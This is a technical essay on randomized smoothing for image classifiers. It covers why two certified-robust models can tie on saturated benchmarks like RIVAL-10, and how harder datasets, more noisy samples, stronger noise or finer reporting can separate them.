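Similar and dissimilar classes are likely to cause different problems. A wolf would have nearly the same attributes as a dog, including ears, a tail, hair and a long snout, so the list could describe both animals accurately without distinguishing them. A loaf of bread would have hardly any of the attributes, so a bottleneck model would have to recognize it mainly by the attributes it lacks. Another food with equally few attributes might look much the same to the model.

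When Zhang and colleagues swapped ten of the 18 attributes, the standard ResNet-50 classifier changed 34.7% of its labels with ten dissimilar classes added and 22.0% with ten similar ones. For DenseNet-161, the rates were 35.5% and 14.1% for the standard classifier and 38.4% and 22.2% for the bottleneck model. Dissimilar classes had barely affected the flip rates under noise in the code, but under these large attribute changes, labels flipped more often with dissimilar classes than with similar ones. This limits the researchers' general conclusion that less similar classes go with greater robustness.

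A likely explanation is that swapping attributes has a larger effect on images with few of them. If an object has almost none of the 18 attributes, ten swaps will add nearly ten, including parts such as wings and wheels that belong to the original classes. The generator may then produce an image closer to one of those classes, or one unlike anything in the training data. In either case, a changed label is weak evidence of whether the classifier is robust to plausible changes.

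Another DenseNet-161 experiment tested a longer attribute list on the task with ten dissimilar classes. The table pairs tests that swapped a similar share of each list.

| Swapped attributes | Share of the list | Standard, flip rate | Bottleneck, flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 18 | 28% | 5.31% | 7.08% |
| 7 of 27 | 26% | 7.04% | 4.28% |
| 7 of 18 | 39% | 14.50% | 17.31% |
| 10 of 27 | 37% | 14.24% | 10.30% |

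At both shares, the bottleneck model's flip rate was about 40% lower with 27 attributes. The standard classifier's rate hardly changed at the larger share and rose at the smaller one. As a result, the bottleneck model went from less stable than the standard classifier to more stable. The gaps are large compared with the variation across subsets, which was below 0.5 points for each rate.

The attributes affect the standard classifier's results even though it doesn't use them to choose a label. The concept autoencoder uses them to generate the images, and the bottleneck model uses them to make the predictions that determine which images pass the agreement filter. Under the strongest noise in the code, the standard classifier's flip rate rose from 0.29% with 18 attributes to 1.24% with 27, so the longer list evidently changed the images or which of them passed the filter. Some of the bottleneck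 model's improvement may have the same cause. Researchers could isolate the effect of its attribute list by generating one set of images and classifying it with bottleneck models that use 18 and 27 attributes, without filtering out the images on which the models disagree.

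## In what other ways can a harder test set be built?

Zhang and colleagues made RIVAL-10 harder by adding classes, which also lowered the maximum radius and brought in objects that the 18 attributes describe badly. Researchers could instead move to a dataset with more and finer classes, swap the classes for ones that are more similar to each other, surround the object with distracting content, or collect new images of the same classes.

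| Construction | Example | What changes | What can stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| More and finer classes | CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 | Number and similarity of classes, images per class | Image size, total number of images |
| Similar classes, same number | Imagenette to ImageWoof | Similarity of classes | Number of classes, source of the photographs |
| Distracting content | CIFAR-10 pictures on large backgrounds | Irrelevant pixels, input size | Classes and objects |
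| New images | CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1 | The photographs | Classes, image size |

### More and finer classes

CIFAR-100 images are the same size as CIFAR-10 images, but they fall into 100 classes instead of 10. Both datasets have 50,000 training images, so each class has 5,000 training examples in CIFAR-10 and only 500 in CIFAR-100.

Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026), in *RRISE*, report two models that seem to tie on CIFAR-10 and differ widely on CIFAR-100. Their aim was to avoid classifying thousands of noisy copies of every new image. They train a second network, called a surrogate, to predict the vote from a single look at the clean image:

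1. They count the base classifier's votes on 10,000 noisy copies of each training image.
2. They train the surrogate to predict these vote shares from the clean image.
3. On separate images, they measure how far the surrogate overestimates the winning share, and choose an offset δ large enough to cover the error at a stated confidence.
4. For a new image, they subtract δ from the predicted winning share q. If q − δ exceeds one half, the certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(q − δ).

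The two models are surrogates with the same architecture, training targets and training objective. One starts from random weights and the other from the base classifier's weights. The table shows the percentages that Park and colleagues report as certified accuracy at radius zero.

| Dataset | Classes | Random start | Base-classifier start |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 10 | 87.50 | 87.96 |
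| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 72.79 | 72.77 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 17.76 | 40.04 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 22.37 | 29.06 |

The standard deviation across three seeds is below one point in every case, so variation between seeds doesn't explain the 22-point gap on CIFAR-100. But the number of classes can't be its only cause, because Tiny ImageNet has twice as many classes and a gap of less than seven points. Between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Park and colleagues also changed the network from a ResNet-18 to an EfficientNet-B0, lowered σ from 0.25 to 0.10 and increased training from 200 to 500 epochs (passes through the data).

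The likely reason for the gap is that 500 images per class are too few to train a network from scratch. On CIFAR-100, the surrogate that started from the base classifier scored highest after one epoch, so most of its score comes from what the base classifier had already learned. The gap therefore seems to reflect a real difference in the surrogates' starting points, which has little to do with how similar the classes are.

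The scores in the table also can't be certified accuracies as the paper defines them. On CIFAR-100, the surrogate with the random start has an offset δ of 0.98. Since q is at most 1, q − δ is at most 0.02, so no image can get a certificate and the certified accuracy should be zero, but the table reports 17.76%. In other tests, Park and colleagues change δ considerably by varying the confidence level, yet the reported scores stay the same to two decimal places. The column apparently counts correct labels whether or not the image has a certificate.

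Other figures in the paper allow a partial correction. Park and colleagues report how many images have q − δ between 0.5 and 0.75, and how many of those the surrogate labels correctly. For the surrogate that started from the base classifier, δ is 0.42 on CIFAR-100, so q − δ cannot exceed 0.58 and this range includes every certified image. The range contains 29.84% of the test set, and the surrogate labels 74.27% of those images correctly. The comparison on CIFAR-100 is therefore a certified accuracy of about 22% against zero.

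On CIFAR-10, the same calculation gives about 57% for the random start. The figures aren't enough to calculate certified accuracy for the base-classifier start, but they show that the two models differ. The random start has an offset of 0.28, so the largest radius it can report is about 0.15. With an offset of 0.03, the base-classifier start can report a radius of up to about 0.47. The borderline range contains 67.58% of images for the random start and 16.83% for the base-classifier start. CIFAR-10 was hard enough to separate these models, which tie only in a column that ignores the radii.

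Changing the dataset can also reverse a ranking. When Park and colleagues trained whole surrogates with cross-entropy, the objective they recommend, the random start scored higher on CIFAR-10 (72.56% versus 70.93%) but much lower on CIFAR-100 (24.21% versus 35.80%). These scores also measure accuracy, not certificates.

### Similar classes at a constant count

Imagenette and ImageWoof each contain ten ImageNet classes. Imagenette's classes, such as churches, parachutes and garbage trucks, are easy to tell apart, while ImageWoof's are all dog breeds. *AIM* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2025) lists ImageWoof among the challenging datasets for its method, which trains networks to rely on the object rather than misleading surroundings.

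Imagenette and ImageWoof are a good pair for testing the separability explanation because they have the same number of classes and therefore the same maximum radius. If two models tied on Imagenette but differed on ImageWoof with the same σ and sample count, the similarity of ImageWoof's classes would be the most likely reason. Researchers would have to choose the networks carefully, though. A network pretrained on all of ImageNet has already learned to distinguish ImageWoof's dog breeds, so the test may be much easier for it than for a network trained from scratch.

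None of the certification studies discussed here has made this comparison on the pair, but a similar problem arose on Imagenette in a study of attacks. In *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models*, Räber, Plesner and colleagues (2025) tested a defence that compresses and decompresses each picture before classifying it, which is meant to discard the attacker's changes along with other fine detail. They compared JPEG with two learned compression methods, ELIC and HiFiC. The table gives a ResNet-50's accuracy on Imagenette in per cent. The attack takes ten small steps, each in the direction that most increases the classifier's error, and the column headings give the largest change to any pixel value.

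| Defence | Attacker allows for the compression? | No attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | No | 100 | 99 | 98 | 97 |
| ELIC | No | 98 | 98 | 98 | 98 |
| HiFiC | No | 98 | 97 | 96 | 96 |
| JPEG | Yes | 100 | 28 | 21 | 17 |
| ELIC | Yes | 98 | 54 | 28 | 18 |
| HiFiC | Yes | 98 | 38 | 20 | 12 |

When the attacker ignored the compression, all three defences stayed within four points of their original accuracy. Räber and colleagues then repeated some experiments on 1,000 random images from the full ImageNet, where their undefended models were right about 80% of the time. On these images, compression reduced accuracy even without an attack, and stronger attacks did more visible damage. The harder dataset showed losses that had not appeared on Imagenette, but the general trends stayed the same.

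The switch both raised the number of classes from ten to 1,000 and made them more similar. Testing on ImageWoof would have separated the effects of these two changes. The lower half of the table shows that Imagenette was saturated only for the weaker attack. Once the attacker took the compression into account, ELIC led JPEG by 26 points at 4/255. All of these scores are based on failed attacks, so they support only an analogy with certified radii.

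### Distracting content

In *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (2024), Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues built tests for a method that learns to ignore parts of an image. A network takes a noisy copy of the image and predicts a mask that gives every pixel value a weight between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies the image by the mask, adds fresh noise to make a second noisy copy, and classifies a weighted average of the two copies.

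The mask helps against an attacker who may change every value by up to r. In an image with d values, such a change can have a Euclidean length of r√d. The certified limit on r is therefore the usual radius divided by √d, which makes it smaller for larger images. If the mask removes most of the image, it also removes most of the attacker's changes, so the second look needs less noise for the same guarantee.

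Lyu and colleagues placed each 32 × 32 CIFAR-10 picture at a random position along the edge of a larger background photograph, up to 96 × 96 pixels. A larger background adds more irrelevant content but leaves the object and its label unchanged. They also used CelebA, a collection of face photographs, for the task of telling whether the mouth was slightly open. They cropped each photograph at random to 160 × 160 pixels, keeping the mouth at least ten pixels from the edge, so that no fixed mask could locate it. Finally, they tested on unmodified ImageNet photographs.

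The table shows smoothed accuracy in per cent at σ = 1.0.

| Test | Ordinary smoothing | Adaptive smoothing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no background | 48.0 | 49.3 | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 48 × 48 background | 42.5 | 47.6 | 5.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 64 × 64 background | 41.3 | 50.4 | 9.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 96 × 96 background | 33.8 | 56.3 | 22.5 |
| CelebA, random crops | 83.3 | 91.0 | 7.7 |
| ImageNet, unmodified | 43.6 | 44.5 | 0.9 |

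Each CIFAR-10 score comes from 200 test images, so its sampling error is about 3.5 points. The difference without a background could easily be chance, but the difference on the largest background is unlikely to be. The gain over the best competing method on the largest background was 15 points.

The certified accuracies follow the same pattern. At σ = 0.5, adaptive smoothing raised certified accuracy on CelebA from 45.0% to 79.3% for changes of up to 0.004 per value. On ImageNet, at the same σ, it raised certified accuracy from 48.9% to 50.5% for changes of up to 0.001 per value. The method helps on ordinary photographs, but far less than on the two special tests.

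The backgrounds made the task harder for ordinary smoothing and easier for the adaptive method, whose accuracy rose from 49.3% to 56.3% as the image grew. This can happen because a larger background lets the mask remove a larger share of the image, which reduces the noise on the object. For example, suppose the mask keeps exactly the original picture, which fills one ninth of a 96 × 96 image. The noise in the second look then shrinks to a third, and averaging the two looks leaves noise of about 0.45σ on the object, compared with σ in ordinary smoothing.

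The test is still fair, because ignoring a background is a useful ability. But the size of the gap depends on how much background the researchers add, and it is weak evidence of how the methods would compare on pictures that the object fills. Lyu and colleagues openly explain why they added background. On plain CIFAR-10, a fixed mask did slightly better than the adaptive one at the two lower noise levels, which they suggest is probably because those images contain too little irrelevant content to discard.

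### New images of the same classes

CIFAR-10.1 is a set of about 2,000 newly collected images with the ten CIFAR-10 labels. Its creators tried to match the original collection process, keeping the same image size and intended difficulty. The set mainly tests whether years of research on one fixed test set have produced methods that suit those particular images.

New images can break a tie between two models if one of them has benefited from such tuning, but they are much less likely to help when the tie comes from easy classes. If every photograph of a truck is far from every photograph of a frog, new photographs of trucks and frogs will usually be far apart too. Small differences are also harder to detect with 2,000 images, because the sampling error in an accuracy near 70% is about one percentage point, roughly twice that of the original 10,000-image test set.

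In *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) use a related set, CIFAR-10.2, to compare two valid ways to certify classifiers that discard some noisy copies before counting votes. If such a classifier discards nine copies in ten and one label wins 90% of the rest, that label has only 9% of all the copies, so putting 0.9 into the usual formula can give a radius that is too large. One of the two methods certifies more CIFAR-10.2 images than the other, but both apply to the same predictions, so the result doesn't show whether new images separate models. The study's procedure is still a useful precedent, because the researchers fixed their filter before they opened the test set and so could not adjust it to suit those images.

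### Scores at the floor

A test can become so hard that no model gets a useful certificate, and Park and colleagues' results show how suddenly this can happen. On CIFAR-100, at 90% confidence, their recommended surrogate certifies about 43% of the images and the older surrogate with the random start certifies none. At 95% confidence, the recommended surrogate's offset rises from 0.44 to 0.57. This limits its q − δ to at most 0.43, so neither surrogate certifies any images.

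At 95% confidence the two surrogates tie at zero, although they are no more alike than they were at 90%. On its own, this tie is as uninformative as the one at the maximum on RIVAL-10. Even for their main results, Park and colleagues use a confidence of only 75%, far below the 99.9% that is usual in randomized smoothing, and a harder dataset leaves less room to raise it.

Researchers can guard against this by building several levels of difficulty, as Lyu and colleagues did with their four image sizes. Publishing the results for every level shows at which levels the models' results differ and whether their ranking changes.

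### Choosing a test by its result

If a researcher keeps trying harder tests until one separates two tied models, the difference may be due to chance. Suppose the models are equally robust and the researcher tries ten independent tests, each with a 5% chance of showing a significant difference by accident. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the paper reports only that test, readers will see convincing but false evidence that the models differ.

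A real difference between models can also mislead if the test favours one model's strength. Backgrounds favour a model that masks them, fine textures favour a model that preserves detail, and having few images per class favours a model that starts from pretrained weights. The bias is stronger if researchers build the test from images that one of the models gets wrong, because that model has zero accuracy on those images and almost any other model will look better.

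Fixing the classes, the noise levels and the main score before running either model removes the first problem but not the second, because a researcher can predict which test will suit a method without running anything. Results on unmodified data provide a check on this. Lyu and colleagues' ImageNet results confirm that adaptive smoothing can help and show that the special tests exaggerate how much it helps.

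### Which confusions matter?

Similar classes make a test harder partly because models confuse them, but some of these confusions may do no harm. Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Relaxing Local Robustness*, give the example of a model mistaking a leopard for a jaguar. They also point to EuroSAT, a satellite image dataset that gives each image one label even if it shows both a highway and a river. An attacker who switches the prediction from one to the other has arguably achieved nothing, yet the usual certificate treats the switch as a failure.

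Their alternative, affinity robustness, lets researchers list groups of classes, called affinity sets, that a model is allowed to confuse. An input counts as robust if, for some k, the model's k highest-scoring classes stay the same under every perturbation up to the chosen size and all belong to one affinity set. The order of those k classes may change. If leopards and jaguars share an affinity set, an attacker may be able to change a robust input's prediction from "leopard" to "jaguar", but not to "truck".

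Leino and Fredrikson certify this without noise or sampling, by calculating how much a perturbation can change the difference between any two outputs. Suppose the outputs are 5.0 for leopard, 4.8 for jaguar and 1.0 for truck, and an allowed perturbation can change any difference by at most 1.0. Leopard leads jaguar by 0.2, so the usual certificate fails. But leopard and jaguar both lead truck by at least 3.8, so they stay the top two classes, and the input gets an affinity certificate.

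The table shows the percentage of test images for which the correct label belongs to a certified set, under Euclidean perturbations of up to 0.141. Leino and Fredrikson trained a separate model for each rule and averaged over ten runs.

| Dataset | Rule | Certified and correct |
|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | One class only | 74.9 |
| EuroSAT | May confuse a class with highway or river | 79.8 |
| EuroSAT | As above, plus two types of cropland | 81.9 |
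| EuroSAT | Any set of up to three classes | 90.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | One class only | 28.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | Classes in the same superclass | 32.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | Any set of up to five classes | 36.0 |

CIFAR-100's superclasses are 20 predefined groups of five related classes. Allowing confusion within a superclass gives about half the gain of allowing confusion within any set of up to five classes. On EuroSAT, allowing a few plausible confusions gives slightly less than half of the corresponding gain.

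Some of the improvement is automatic, because a looser rule accepts more answers, but the training seems to contribute too. Among the images that the CIFAR-100 model certified with sets of up to five classes, 22% had a set with classes from more than one superclass. Rejecting those sets would have raised that model's share of uncertified images from 56% to about 66%, while the model trained on superclasses left 60% uncertified.

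With randomized smoothing, a simpler version of the same idea is to merge labels before counting votes. Suppose 540 of 1,000 noisy copies of a picture get the label "dog", 440 get "wolf" and 20 get something else. At α = 0.001, the usual procedure abstains because 540 votes are too few to prove a majority for "dog". If dogs and wolves count as one class, that class has 980 votes and a certified radius of about 0.44 at σ = 0.25. The certificate then guarantees that the model will choose "dog" or "wolf", but not which one.

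Affinity sets can distinguish a model that confuses dogs with wolves from one that confuses dogs with trucks, even if both have the same ordinary certified accuracy. But they can also bring saturation back. If a researcher put all ten ImageWoof breeds into a single affinity set, a model's top ten classes would always be those ten breeds, including the right one, so every model would score 100%. The sets must therefore depend on what the classifier is used for. Breeds can share a set if the system only counts dogs, but not if it has to identify the breed. If researchers choose the sets before testing and report both the ordinary and affinity scores, readers can see how much of a model's apparent weakness comes from confusions that matter.

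## Can differences be recovered without changing the test set?

A harder test set takes work to build and may favour one of the models. When two models tie, researchers can first look for a difference on the existing test set. They can draw more noisy copies of each image, use stronger noise, or report the existing votes in more detail.

### More noisy copies

With n noisy copies per image, the largest radius the one-sided formula can give is σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)). Drawing more copies raises this limit, which widens the range over which the models' radii can differ.

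Suppose one model gives the winning class 99.9% of the votes on every image and another gives it 99.99%. The table shows the average radius each would get at α = 0.001.

| Noisy copies per image | Limit | p_A = 0.999 | p_A = 0.9999 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 2.37σ | 2.45σ | 0.08σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 2.83σ | 3.13σ | 0.30σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 3.00σ | 3.50σ | 0.50σ |
| Unlimited | none | 3.09σ | 3.72σ | 0.63σ |

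The radii reflect only about an eighth of the true difference with 1,000 copies, but about four fifths with 100,000.

The number of noisy copies sampled per input matters less on ordinary test sets. Seferis, Kollias and Cheng certified Cohen and colleagues' published models with different numbers of copies in *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency* (2024). On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, the average radius was 0.203 with 100 copies, 0.319 with 1,000 and 0.385 with 10,000. Across all noise levels, going from 1,000 to 10,000 copies raised the average radius by 15% to 24% on CIFAR-10 and by 22% to 43% on ImageNet.

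Seferis and colleagues also derived a rule that the average radius with n copies is about 1 − 1.64z/√n of what unlimited copies would give, where z is 3.29 at α = 0.001. That is 83% for 1,000 copies and 98% for 100,000, so using 100 times as many copies would raise the average by only about 19%. They conclude that far fewer copies are often enough.

That advice doesn't suit a saturated test, because the rule assumes that p_A is not too close to 1 and uses a normal approximation that treats a unanimous vote as having no uncertainty. If an image's votes stay unanimous when n rises from 1,000 to 100,000, its certified radius grows by 55%, from 2.46σ to 3.81σ. But if both models' votes stay unanimous, the tie remains, so the extra copies help only if some of them get a different label.

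The published averages for RIVAL-10 give a rough idea of how often that would happen. The ResNet-50 models averaged 2.463σ at σ = 0.10, which is the maximum for 1,000 copies if each confidence bound has an error probability of 0.001. A single dissenting vote lowers an image's radius by about 0.11σ, so for the average to stay at the maximum, at most about one image in 100 can have received one. At that rate, 100,000 copies would produce less than one dissenting vote per image on average, and the models might still tie.

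At σ = 0.30, the averages of 0.7376 and 0.7375 are slightly below the limit of 0.7390, as we would expect if about one image in twenty had a dissenting vote. With 100,000 copies, each model would then average four or five dissenting votes per image, which should be enough to compare them.

The computation grows in proportion to the number of noisy copies per input. Zhang and colleagues' five subsets of 200 inputs require a million copies per noise level at 1,000 copies per input, and would require 100 million at 100,000 per input. Both models can share the copies, but the generator has to produce each one. If generating and classifying 1,000 pictures took one second, the run for each noise level would grow from 17 minutes to 28 hours.

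Large models take much longer to certify. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) certified a model that answers questions about images, using another language model to sort its answers into harmful and harmless. On four graphics processors, certifying an image took 2.8 seconds with 100 copies and about 38 seconds with 1,000. At the 1,000-copy rate, 100,000 copies would take about an hour per image, or 44 days for 1,000 images.

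### Stronger noise

Stronger noise can separate models without extra copies. Suppose two models have flat decision boundaries at distances of 0.8 and 1.2 from an image. At σ = 0.25 and 1,000 copies, the maximum reportable radius is 0.62, and both models will usually get a radius close to it. At σ = 0.50, the maximum rises to 1.23. The winning class now gets about 945 of the 1,000 votes from the first model and 992 from the second, which gives certified radii of about 0.70 and 1.02.

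The noise level σ is part of a smoothed classifier, so changing σ changes the classifier. A lead at σ = 0.50 doesn't show which model is more robust when used with σ = 0.25. Researchers often retrain the base classifier for each noise level, and then the networks differ too.

Sun and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results show that rankings can depend on σ. The training method Consistency had a larger average radius than SmoothAdv at σ = 0.50 (0.716 against 0.684) but a smaller one at σ = 1.00 (0.757 against 0.790). Stronger noise also reduces accuracy. Models trained with plain Gaussian noise classified 81.3% of unperturbed images correctly at σ = 0.25 and 51.5% at σ = 1.00. Researchers who raise the noise to break a tie should therefore report every noise level they tried.

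### What the average radius rewards

The radius grows faster as p_A approaches 1, so a small gain on an easy image can raise the average certified radius more than a larger gain on a hard one. Raising p_A from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.25σ to an image's radius, while raising it from 0.999 to 0.9999 adds 0.63σ. Sun and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using the average because they can raise it by improving a model on easy images and neglecting hard ones.

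Their theorem uses an extreme case, a trivial classifier that always gives the same label. This classifier has p_A = 1 everywhere, and it is right on every image of that class and wrong on all others. With K equally common classes, its average radius is therefore the maximum reportable radius divided by K. That maximum grows without bound as n increases, so the average does too.

But the growth is very slow. On a ten-class test with σ = 1, the trivial classifier has an average certified radius of 0.38 with 100,000 copies per image. To match 0.844, the highest CIFAR-10 average in Sun and colleagues' paper, it would need about 4 × 10¹⁷. Its smoothed accuracy of 10% would also show that it is trivial.

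The problem is more practical with two classes. Sun and colleagues compare the trivial classifier with one that has p_A = 0.9 on every image, using σ = 1 and α = 0.001. The last two rows extend their calculation.

| Noisy copies | Trivial classifier | p_A = 0.9 everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |
| 1,000 | 1.23 | 1.11 |
| 100,000 | 1.91 | 1.26 |

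As more copies are drawn, the two models swap ranks twice before the trivial classifier's lead widens. The number of copies can therefore change which model has the higher average, even though neither model has changed.

To test whether neglecting hard images improves results, Sun and colleagues deliberately neglected them in training. After 60 or 70 of 150 passes through the CIFAR-10 training data, they discarded every image whose p_A was below 0.4 or 0.5, depending on the noise level. They then showed the network the easiest remaining images more often and searched for noise that would still make it misclassify images. The table compares the results with those of CAT-RS, the best earlier method, and with training on plain Gaussian noise.

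| σ | Training images kept | Average radius, CAT-RS | Average radius, Sun and colleagues | Unperturbed accuracy, Gaussian training | Unperturbed accuracy, Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 91% | 0.562 | 0.564 | 81.3% | 76.6% |
| 0.50 | 80% | 0.757 | 0.760 | 68.7% | 59.3% |
| 1.00 | 58% | 0.815 | 0.844 | 51.5% | 42.0% |

Only the lead at σ = 1.00 is convincing. Over three training runs, the method averaged 0.561 at σ = 0.25, slightly below CAT-RS. On ImageNet it came close to the best earlier averages but did not beat them. Still, the method was designed to ignore hard images, and it matched what years of published work had achieved on this score.

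Discarding hard images did not cause most of the loss in accuracy at the lower noise levels. At σ = 0.25, discarding alone left accuracy on unperturbed images almost unchanged, at 81.2%, and raised certified accuracy at every larger radius in the comparison. Training on misleading noise without discarding images lowered unperturbed accuracy to 76.7%. At σ = 1.00, however, discarding alone lowered unperturbed accuracy from 51.5% to 46.8%.

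Sun and colleagues examined ten papers from 2020 to 2024 that trained their own models and claimed the best results. Seven of them relied on the average radius without improving certified accuracy at every radius.

### The distribution of p_A

Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the whole distribution of p_A, estimated from about 100,000 noisy copies per image. For each value p between 0.5 and 1, this distribution gives the share of images that the model labels correctly with p_A of at least p. If one model has a larger share at every p, it has higher certified accuracy at every radius, whatever the sample count or confidence level. If each model has the larger share at some values of p, the better model depends on the radius.

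The curves cross in their CIFAR-10 results. At σ = 0.50, their method has the highest average radius but is the worst of the methods they compare when p_A is below 0.75. Among the other methods, however, CAT-RS beats SmoothMix over the whole range.

Readers can also use the distribution to predict results for a test that uses fewer noisy copies of each image, without running the model again. To certify a radius of 0.5 at σ = 1.00 with 100 copies and α = 0.01, an image needs a p_A of about 0.81. Sun and colleagues' model reaches this value on 31.6% of images, so that is its expected certified accuracy.

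For saturated models, the usual plot from 0.5 to 1 is nearly useless because both curves stay at 100% until the right-hand edge. Plotting the dissent rate, 1 − p_A, on a logarithmic scale would spread out that edge and clearly separate a rate of one in 1,000 from one in 100,000.

A different scale can't replace missing data, though. With 1,000 copies, the smallest measurable dissent rate above zero is one in 1,000. Even with 100,000 copies, an image with a true rate of one in 100,000 has a 37% chance of showing no dissent. Sun and colleagues treat the measured distribution as the true one, which works well over most of the range but not near zero.

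### Other certificates from the same votes

A better certification formula might reveal differences between models using the votes that researchers already have. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2023) offer a way to check this in *It's Simplex! Disaggregating Measures to Improve Certified Robustness*. They treat every possible pair of probabilities for the top two classes as a point in a triangle, so they can compare formulas at every point without choosing a model or dataset. They then plot where the images of a real test set fall in the triangle.

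The best formula depends on the position in the triangle. On ImageNet at σ = 1, the one-sided formula gave the largest radius for 66% of images. A new formula based on differential privacy, a theory of how much one input can affect a random output, gave the largest radius for 28%. Taking the largest radius from three formulas raised the share of images with a radius above 0.05 from 89% to 98%.

This gain comes partly from the choice of baseline, because the one-sided formula can't certify a winner with less than half of the votes. Cullen and colleagues mention the two-sided formula but leave it out of their experiments, although no valid certificate that uses only the same two probabilities can exceed it.

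Their method compares formulas, but the triangle can also help compare models. Two models with the same p_A may differ in whether the losing votes go to one rival class or are spread over many. But if the votes are unanimous on every image, both models have every image at the same corner of the triangle, so any formula that uses only these votes will give both models the same radius.

A certificate can distinguish models that give every noisy copy of an input the same label if it uses their average confidence instead of their votes. Cullen and colleagues also certify these averages. If two models label every copy "truck", one with an average confidence of 0.99 and the other with 0.80, their certificates would differ. But multiplying a network's outputs by a constant before converting them to confidences can raise the confidence without changing any label, so a difference in confidence may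 reflect only how the researchers scaled the outputs.

### The worst class

Two models with the same overall score may have different weaknesses. In *Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, Jin, Huang and colleagues (2025) report the certified accuracy of each model's weakest class. They also propose a training penalty to reduce the confusions that contribute most to a network's errors.

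In one of the CIFAR-10 comparisons, at σ = 0.25 and a radius of 0.25, the original model and the version trained with the penalty both have an overall certified accuracy of 60.0%. In the worst class, the original scores 32% and the new version 42%, which is 16 and 21 of the 50 test images per class. This ten-point gap has a standard error of nearly ten points, so it could easily be due to chance. The new version also does better in the worst class at most other settings, but those results come from the same 500 images, so they can't independently confirm the gap.

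On Tiny ImageNet, Jin and colleagues picked the class on which the original model did worst and tested both models on it. The original scored 12% at a radius of 0.05, and the new version scored 18%. This choice can favour the new version, because a class may come last partly through bad luck that another model wouldn't share. A different class may also have become the weakest after training. Choosing the class on one set of images and testing on another would remove the bias from luck.

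Worst-class accuracy is most useful when a test is close to saturation. If a model scores 99% on ten equally large classes and all its errors are in one class, its accuracy on that class is 90%. If models score 100% overall, they also score 100% on every class, so worst-class accuracy can't separate them unless researchers test at a larger radius.

### Counting images at the limit

The simplest addition to a report is the number of images at the maximum reportable radius, which researchers can count from votes they already have. To compare two models, they should sort the images into four groups: those at the maximum for both models, for only the first, for only the second, and for neither. Images at the maximum for both don't show which model is better. If the models are equally robust, the counts for only the first and only the second should be similar, and a sign test shows whether they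 differ by more than chance.

An average doesn't show which images fell below the limit. The RIVAL-10 averages at σ = 0.30 suggest that about 45 images in 1,000 did so for each model. If these were the same images, the models probably share weaknesses; otherwise, they have different weaknesses that happen to lower their averages by about the same amount.

### Two tied models

Suppose researchers test two models on 1,000 images, 100 from each of ten classes, with σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001. On every image, Model A gives a different label to one noisy copy in a million. Model B does the same except on 40 of the 100 frog images, where it gives a different label to one copy in 1,000. With unlimited copies, those 40 images would have a radius of 0.77 under Model B and 1.19 under Model A.

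The table shows the results that the researchers could expect. The rows at σ = 0.50 assume flat decision boundaries.

| Measure | σ | Copies per image | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed accuracy | 0.25 | 1,000 | 100% | 100% |
| Certified accuracy at 0.50 | 0.25 | 1,000 | 100% | 100% |
| Same, worst class | 0.25 | 1,000 | 100% | 100% |
| Average certified radius | 0.25 | 1,000 | 0.616 | 0.615 |
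| Images at the limit | 0.25 | 1,000 | 999 | 974 |
| Certified accuracy at 0.85 | 0.25 | 100,000 | 100% | 96% |
| Same, worst class | 0.25 | 100,000 | 100% | 60% |
| Certified accuracy at 0.85 | 0.50 | 1,000 | 100% | 96% |
| Same, worst class | 0.50 | 1,000 | 100% | 60% |

The number of images at the limit shows a difference between the models without extra work, even though the first four rows look like a tie. In a typical result, 973 images are at the limit for both models, 26 for Model A only and one for Model B only. Equally robust models would produce a split this uneven less than once in a million tests. Sorting the 26 images by class would show that nearly all are frogs.

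The count shows that Model B is less robust on some images but not by how much. Drawing 100,000 copies instead of 1,000 would measure the difference for the original smoothed classifiers, but it takes a hundred times as much computation. Doubling the noise gives the same certified accuracies with only 1,000 copies if the decision boundaries are flat, but real boundaries may not be, and the results apply to different smoothed classifiers. Another certification formula would hardly help, because nearly all the votes are unanimous.

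A smaller difference would be harder to find. If Model B gave a different label to one in 100,000 copies of each of the 40 frogs, probably none of the frogs would drop below the limit with 1,000 copies at σ = 0.25, and the count would tie as well. At σ = 0.50, again assuming flat boundaries, each of those frogs would get about 16 dissenting votes under Model B and about nine under Model A.
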